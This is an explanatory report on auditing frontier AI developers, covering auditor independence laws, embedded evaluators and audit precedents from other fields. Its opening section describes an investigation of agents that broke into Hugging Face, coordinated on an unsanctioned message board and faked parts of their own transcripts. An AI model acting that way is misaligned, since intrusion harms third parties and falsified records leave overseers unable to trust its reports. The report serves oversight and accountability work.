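In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

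OpenAI gave the investigators material that outsiders rarely get: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of that selection and kept asking for more data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.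 Auditors can use this method when they have two sets of records that should match, although here both sets came from OpenAI.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one that was heavily involved in organizing the others.

The investigators could not query the internal research model behind roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same again, or something worse. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from it too. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

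The agreed scope covered only June 26 to July 13, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so their work should not be read as an endorsement of the report.

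Even the transcripts were imperfect evidence. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. However, in more than 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked small parts of their own records to make it look as if they had run a different command. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught errors in its work and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

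OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, and they had to paraphrase some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made changes to its emphasis and tone. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

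This investigation fits none of the four assurance levels. Its access to the raw reasoning of an unreleased model went beyond a typical AAL-1 audit, but it lasted only six days and covered a single incident. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the main model. An AAL-2 audit might have found the message boards in May if staff had recorded them as incidents. The levels are useful shorthand, but an audit report should also describe the auditors' access, time and methods separately, because a single level can hide a serious weakness in any of them.

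The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That amount alone falls within the estimated price of a complete AAL-1 audit. If incidents keep growing in size, computing may become a large part of an audit's cost.

### Longer visits, with conditions

In November 2026, OpenAI announced voluntary assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, research groups that test or analyze AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on their needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

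OpenAI limits what its outside assessors can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

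OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessors' access and that they can ask to meet other staff.

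A governance audit is seriously limited if auditors can interview only pre-approved staff. In one version of the late-signature example, the sales team had promised the model to a customer for Tuesday. An auditor who could meet only approved safety researchers might never hear about that promise. Four months is long enough for an AAL-2 audit, but auditors can't get some of the evidence it requires because of the restrictions on which staff they can interview.

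### Secrecy and its price

An Illinois act will give auditors a legal right of access from 2028, which would put them in a stronger position than an invitation does. Their access includes the unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes under the act. But the act also lets the developer require confidentiality, insist that the auditor read material on its premises, and restrict her from taking notes or copying, keeping or removing anything.

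Developers have good reason for such rules, because each auditor gives attackers another place to steal from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed its systems while a software flaw exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model outputs stored in the database by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive data in either case. It tightly controls access to its most sensitive material, such as details of training methods and internal incidents.

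A ban on notes nevertheless damages the audit. The auditor can't easily compare a document she read in March with one she reads in June, and a colleague can't check her reasoning. The ban also conflicts with the act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors should document their work well enough for another experienced auditor to follow it. A better arrangement would keep the notes in the developer's building, on a computer that only the auditor can unlock. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar compromises, such as using monitored devices and dividing the most sensitive subjects among auditors.

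The developer publishes the finished report with redactions and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If they request access, they still get a redacted report. The developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

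An example is the finding that the company released a model a day before anyone reviewed the safeguards, although the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. If the threshold and dates were blacked out, an official would learn only that the company had released a model before a review. She couldn't tell how serious the lapse was, or whether another company had made the same mistake.

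The Illinois act gives state officials no routine right to see unredacted audit reports. Legislators evidently foresaw that officials might obtain one, because Illinois exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from its public records law. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted report on request.

California may return to that approach. The state's November 2026 recommendations would require licensed independent verification organizations, which assess models or developers, to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations would need legislation to take effect. California's existing laws on AI auditors don't require developers to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework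 For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

Unredacted findings would let officials judge how serious a lapse was, spot the same weakness at several companies and check whether a developer had redacted too much. But state computers would become a target for thieves, and employees might speak less freely if they knew everything they said could reach an enforcement agency.

The need for secrecy is a much stronger reason to keep the details from the public than from a few officials. Illinois already plans to receive confidential summaries of risks from internal use and to restrict them to staff who need them, so it could handle audit reports the same way. If the worry is about storing the full report, officials could read it at the developer's offices, as auditors may have to. For everyone else, there is a simpler safeguard. The report on the METR investigation opens with a statement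 by the investigators that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Illinois could require its auditors to sign a similar statement on the published copy.

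## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

An auditor's signed statement that the redactions hide nothing important is worth little if she depends on the developer for her next contract. Laws and companies have started to set rules about who may audit and on what terms. But an AI developer's own employees do most of the checking, before an outside auditor arrives.

### Three lines inside the company

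Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines model. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, and they are expected to control it. The second line is specialists, for example in security or compliance, who set rules for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that the managers it checks can't suppress its findings.

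In the example of the twelve releases, the engineers and sales staff are in the first line, and the chief safety officer, who reviews the risk assessments, is in the second. An internal auditor would check whether he reviewed them before each release. With access to the deployment log, the internal auditor could have told the board about the seventh release within days, while the outside auditor might not report it until early 2029.

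Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue, in 2024, that internal audit could cover risks at AI developers that model tests miss. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues describe what an internal audit unit would do. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover three or more past releases. Internal auditors can carry out audits more often and examine different things at different intervals.

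Gomez and her co-authors sort audits into three levels. Audits of the model, such as checking whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. But they are expensive, need scarce specialists, may delay a release and go out of date quickly as attackers find new tricks. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access to model weights or the monitoring of users, stay valid longer, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Audits of governance cost the least and stay valid longest, because the rules on who may stop a release rarely change. A company might therefore check its filters continuously, its access controls every quarter and its release committee once a year.

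The company also has to decide whether to employ these auditors or hire an outside firm. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets to outsiders, but an outside firm will usually look more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a permanent head of internal audit who brings in specialists and gives each only the information the job requires.

An internal auditor works for the company she audits, which is an obvious weakness. She may own shares in it, and a founder who controls the board may be able to remove her. Schuett himself named independence as a difficulty in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Her reports also normally go to the board, not the public. She can still make an outside audit cheaper and better, because an outside auditor who has tested a sample of her work can rely on some of the rest.

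No law discussed here clearly requires developers to have an internal audit unit. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest. Its signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management works and have the results reported to the board, but they can choose who does the assessment. The ten topics of an Illinois safety framework include internal governance but don't mention internal audit.

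### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no legal duties. National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
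2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it has found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

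The first layer covers the work of the first line and part of the second. The team in the second layer could be a real internal audit unit or a renamed compliance department, depending largely on whether it answers to the board committee and whether managers can replace its head. The Accord doesn't prescribe how the committee operates or what it must do about a serious finding.

The third layer is even less definite. The Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no method, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could both keep the promise even if one's assessment was far more rigorous than the other's. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because a developer could hire the consultants who designed its filters,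 give them a week and call the result an independent assessment.

Before the Accord, most companies had promised little of this in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored 0% on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive position with specific responsibility for risk, and the median score on that criterion was 0%.

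Companies had the most to learn from each other on governance. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also predate the Accord, whose six signatories have endorsed internal checking and outside audits. However, the Accord is only one page long, so it gives an auditor much less to check than a detailed framework would.

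### Who may call herself an auditor

Illinois and California have gone further than the Accord. The Illinois act bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on September 9, 2026.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who may audit | Main rules on independence |
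|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from January 1, 2028 | An independent and competent third party | No financial interest in the developer; no fee tied to the result |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Registered auditors | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work; 12-month gap for former staff |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; state must publish criteria by May 1, 2027 | Any eligible auditor, but only some gain recognition as IVOs | State to set criteria; IVOs must report relevant sources of funding |
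| White House Accord | Voluntary | An independent auditor or evaluator | Not defined |

Under AB 1405, a firm that designed a developer's incident procedure can't later audit that procedure. According to Mondaq, the 12-month gap applies to individuals who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit. If an engineer ran a developer's access controls until June 2028, an audit firm can't assign her to check them before June 2029. The gap doesn't cover an auditor who hopes that the developer will hire her after the audit. The general ban on financial, employment and other interests would have to cover that case.

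Under AB 1405, registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. This duty is hard to reconcile with the Illinois act, which lets a developer forbid its auditor to keep or copy documents. An AB 1405 report must also describe the audit's limitations and the remedies for any deficiencies, neither of which the Illinois act explicitly requires.

AB 1405 covers only audits of the internal controls companies need to comply with state law, so a laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a virus may not need to register. Auditors must list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that an audit of a San Francisco company to satisfy Illinois law would also fall outside AB 1405. Since California doesn't require developers to buy an audit, the registry will do little for frontier AI unless California makes audits compulsory or Illinois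 starts to use it.

SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier. The state will recognize auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described IVOs as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. The Illinois audit mostly leaves out this question of adequacy.

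According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify the safety of AI models. Developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits in return. The law as passed has no such certification, though a court may still take an audit into account. An IVO must report each year to the state agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence.

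SB 813 gave the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set up the scheme. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, moves this up eight months by directing the agency to publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. It also sets a deadline of December 1, 2027, for the auditor registry under AB 1405, though one passage in Mondaq incorrectly gives May 1. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029.

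Virginia's legislature has asked its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state could license independent AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill early in 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor can satisfy all these rules and still have reason to be lenient. She owns no shares in the developer, her fee is fixed and she has never worked there, but she wants the developer to hire her again next year.

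Evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports.

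An evaluator that takes no fees can still come under pressure because it depends on developers for access. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states, but companies give it access to models and free use of them. Without access, METR can't assess an unreleased model. It could evaluate models from DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement because those developers publish their weights. To evaluate a closed model, an evaluator has to accept the developer's conditions. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

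Specialist auditors are especially vulnerable to depending on one client's fees because they have so few potential clients. Under the international ethics code for accountants, an auditor's independence counts as threatened if a listed company provides more than 15% of the auditor's fees for two years in a row. A firm that audited only frontier developers and charged each the same fee would need at least seven clients to stay below that threshold, since each of six clients would provide 16.7% of its income and each of seven would provide 14.3%. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten leading American developers, so the firm would have to audit most of the industry.

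A large accounting firm can afford to lose one AI developer as a client, but it has more to lose than the audit fee if it also sells that developer tax advice or consulting. Rules about financial interests need to cover everything the auditor's firm sells to the developer, including other departments' work.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the risk to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. The comparison works best when auditors have to judge whether something is adequate, since competent auditors can disagree about that.

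### Four ways to loosen the tie

Licensing lets a state remove auditors who are incompetent or too close to their clients. California already has a mild version of this power, since it can strike an auditor from its registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. In November 2026, state officials and a panel of four experts recommended licensing IVOs and revoking the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. Unlike recognition under SB 813, this licensing would be part of a compulsory system, in which companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

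Licensing sets a minimum standard for auditors, but a developer could still pick the most agreeable auditor who meets it. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a license when only a handful of organizations have one, because too few auditors would be left to do the work.

Having the state assign auditors addresses the central problem, because an auditor gains nothing by pleasing a company that didn't choose her. Under the November recommendations, California would only consider doing this. Officials would have to know which auditors can handle which questions and check each for conflicts. They might also be tempted to choose a harsh auditor for an unpopular company, so drawing at random from the qualified candidates would be better. A developer that can't choose its auditor also has more reason to withhold documents from her, so the law would need to include a firm right of access and a quick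 way to settle disputes.

With pooled fees, companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Siegel-Singh favors this, and Anthropic has endorsed it. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund would have $20 million, and its managers could spend more on auditing the riskiest companies regardless of what each had paid. But a company that still chooses its auditor can reward a lenient one with repeat business, so pooled fees should be combined with having someone else choose the auditor, as in an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

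California's proposed surcharge on audit fees would pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. It would not remove the link between a developer and its auditor.

The fourth remedy, rotation, forces a company to change auditors after some years. American companies must already replace the lead partner on their financial audit every five years. Rotation limits how close an auditor and a company can become, and a new auditor may find what the old one overlooked. But the new auditor must also learn systems that take months to understand. The investigators at OpenAI were still correcting a basic misreading of the agents' messages on their third visit. Replacing part of the team each year would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole firm.

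Of these remedies, assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees seems most likely to reduce the conflict of interest. Licensing is useful mainly because it identifies the auditors the state can assign. None of these remedies is law, and Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the recommendations go to a legislature that returns on December 7, 2026. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention licensing or assigning auditors.

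Compulsory audits also face an objection that better independence rules don't answer. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that voluntary tests become a performance for the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both may be right, because a legal duty can guarantee that an audit takes place and that someone sees the result, but not that managers take an interest in what the auditor finds.

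### Who checks the auditors

California's Board of Accountancy will coordinate enforcement of AB 1405 against licensed accountants and their firms. The law deems them to satisfy some of its independence and reporting requirements already, which saves duplicate paperwork. The board's experience is in financial audits, so it will oversee work on model weights and biological weapons without expertise in either unless it hires people who have it.

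Other auditors will answer to the Government Operations Agency, which can investigate complaints. Complaints depend on someone noticing bad work, and outsiders will seldom see enough of a confidential audit to do so. Desai therefore recommends independent quality reviews, in which other professionals examine how the auditor reached her conclusions. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge them. Results are easier to share from a test of a released model, which another laboratory can repeat, than from an audit based on internal messages.

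Illinois relies mostly on disclosure. Readers will learn the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, but the act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. The state could improve this by reopening a few randomly chosen audits each year and having a second team examine the same evidence, so that every auditor would know her work might be checked. The second team would need the original notes, which is another reason not to let developers forbid auditors from keeping them.

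### Evaluators inside the laboratories

While states work on their rules, companies have started to invite evaluators in. OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a laboratory over a longer period. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

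Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR access to its internal systems in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and system access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

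Only METR has this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard for evaluators who work on Anthropic's computers in its offices. The company also chose them, and Reuters reports that it had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish before softening its position.

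OpenAI followed on November 16 with its four outside assessments. Apollo Research has a team of six and will publish two reports. It will check four claims, including that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers and that models have not attempted this inside the company. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

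The terms for talking to staff are stricter. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If the same rule applied to the late signature, and a salesperson told the auditor that a promise to a customer had driven the release, the auditor could report that reason only if OpenAI confirmed it or she found the promise in writing.

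The other three engagements are narrower still or less independent:

- METR will examine one reinforcement learning run, a smaller scope than it had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's own tests of alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without really doing the task) as examples of what those tests should catch. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
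- Goodfire will help monitor training and debug models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks like contract work. More importantly, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of them is therefore a governance audit. They may reveal a great deal about the models without examining the board, the release decisions or the authority of the safety staff.

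By late November, Anthropic had come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a useful program that fell well short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI describes the program as a first phase and has published protocols for it, which include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the OpenAI agreement, warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo's own reports will show how well its work met those conditions.

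### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's program was under suspicion from the start because the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. If they did, the company had a legitimate concern, since outside evaluators can't work in a laboratory whose staff ignore the limits on what evaluators may see.

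The researchers see the new program as a retreat from Altman's promise and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, and nobody had a good answer.

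thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified and points to their possible effect on other staff. An employee who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say less, even if the company was right about her former colleagues. An audit that depends on interviews needs a written rule, agreed in advance, on what employees may disclose to the auditor without asking a manager. California's November recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

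### A small pool of auditors

All these plans draw on the same few people. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years, to check four claims. Doing the same at ten developers would take 20 person-years. If each of the ten instead had a permanent team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, the industry would need 60 evaluators who understand frontier models and have no ties to the company they examine. Many people with those skills work for the developers or have done so in the past.

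Money limits the supply too. METR doesn't charge for its assessments and relies on donors, who gave it about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. A high-assurance audit could cost several million dollars a year for each developer, so that would pay for only a few. Larger firms such as Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, can add staff more quickly. But hiring more accountants or programmers won't be enough to meet guidelines that O'Shaughnessy helped to write. They call for experts in fields such as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health, and for attention to the incentives inside the company.

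More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September urging companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. That would reduce any one developer's power over any one evaluator, but it would also require many more people. In Illinois the first audits are due in 2028, whether or not enough qualified auditors exist by then. The state could ease a shortage by letting accountants lead the work on governance and records, with technical specialists joining them for the parts that concern the models. It could also tell developers well before 2028 which combinations of firms it would consider competent.

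## What compulsory audits in other fields have achieved

No developer has completed an audit under the Illinois act, and none has to before 2028. Evidence on whether compulsory audits change what companies do must therefore come from other industries. The strongest evidence comes from western India, where researchers randomly chose which factories got a better audit system.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

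Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

The board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for filing false reports, and no audit firm could stay with a factory for more than three years in a row. Gujarat already had licensing and rotation, two of the remedies proposed for AI auditors. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

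Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the other half got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
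3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at factories that had stayed under the old system, to check how honestly auditors reported there. For airborne particles, auditors had reported only 7% of these factories above the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

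The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, leaving roughly five false reports in every 100 readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better incentives explain the improvement more plausibly than better auditors do.

Six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because factories' wastewater was cleaner. This result is less solid than the one on honesty because it partly depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. The new system hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits.

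The factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report because of how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when paying auditors for accuracy began in the second year, which is some evidence that it had an effect, but the researchers had no comparison group that went without it. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated her measurements, and repeating measurements would have little effect if factories could keep rehiring lenient auditors.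 A legislature that copied only the central pool of fees couldn't expect the same results.

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI better than the size of the effect does. In Illinois, too, the audited company will choose and pay its auditor. But an engineer can remeasure a factory's wastewater ten days later and expect a similar number, while there is no unit for measuring whether mitigations are "adequate". Repeat checks would work best on the factual parts of a governance audit, such as whether the safety officer signed before a release.

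They would also need a different design, because there are so few developers. Suppose Illinois reopened 20% of its audits and ten developers were covered. It would reopen two a year, and an auditor with one client would have a 33% chance (0.8^5) of going five years without a check. Gujarat sampled individual readings instead. If each AI audit tested 60 controls, a second team could repeat 12 of them every year. An auditor who had invented the results for three controls would then face a chance of being caught of

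1 − (48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58) ≈ 49%

in each audit.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the closest precedent in subject matter. It requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain automated tools they use to select people for hiring or promotion. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

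Few employers appeared to comply. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research* counts only the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

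The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore buy the same software, and only the one whose recruiters gave the score more weight than anything else would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

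A missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law, has not found an auditor, or has an audit and is hiding it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The law may also have worked in ways that a count of reports misses. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

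The published audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a hiring tool deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. A tool that selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because most tools are fair, or because employers with bad results didn't publish them.

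Employers had reason to avoid publishing audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a bad ratio could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The city also doesn't require employers to act on the result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. An employer that followed the law could therefore increase its legal risk without making its hiring any fairer.

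Enforcement did little to change this calculation, because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them. The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to complain about hiring tools, the city misdirected 75% of them. The city department that enforces the law had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

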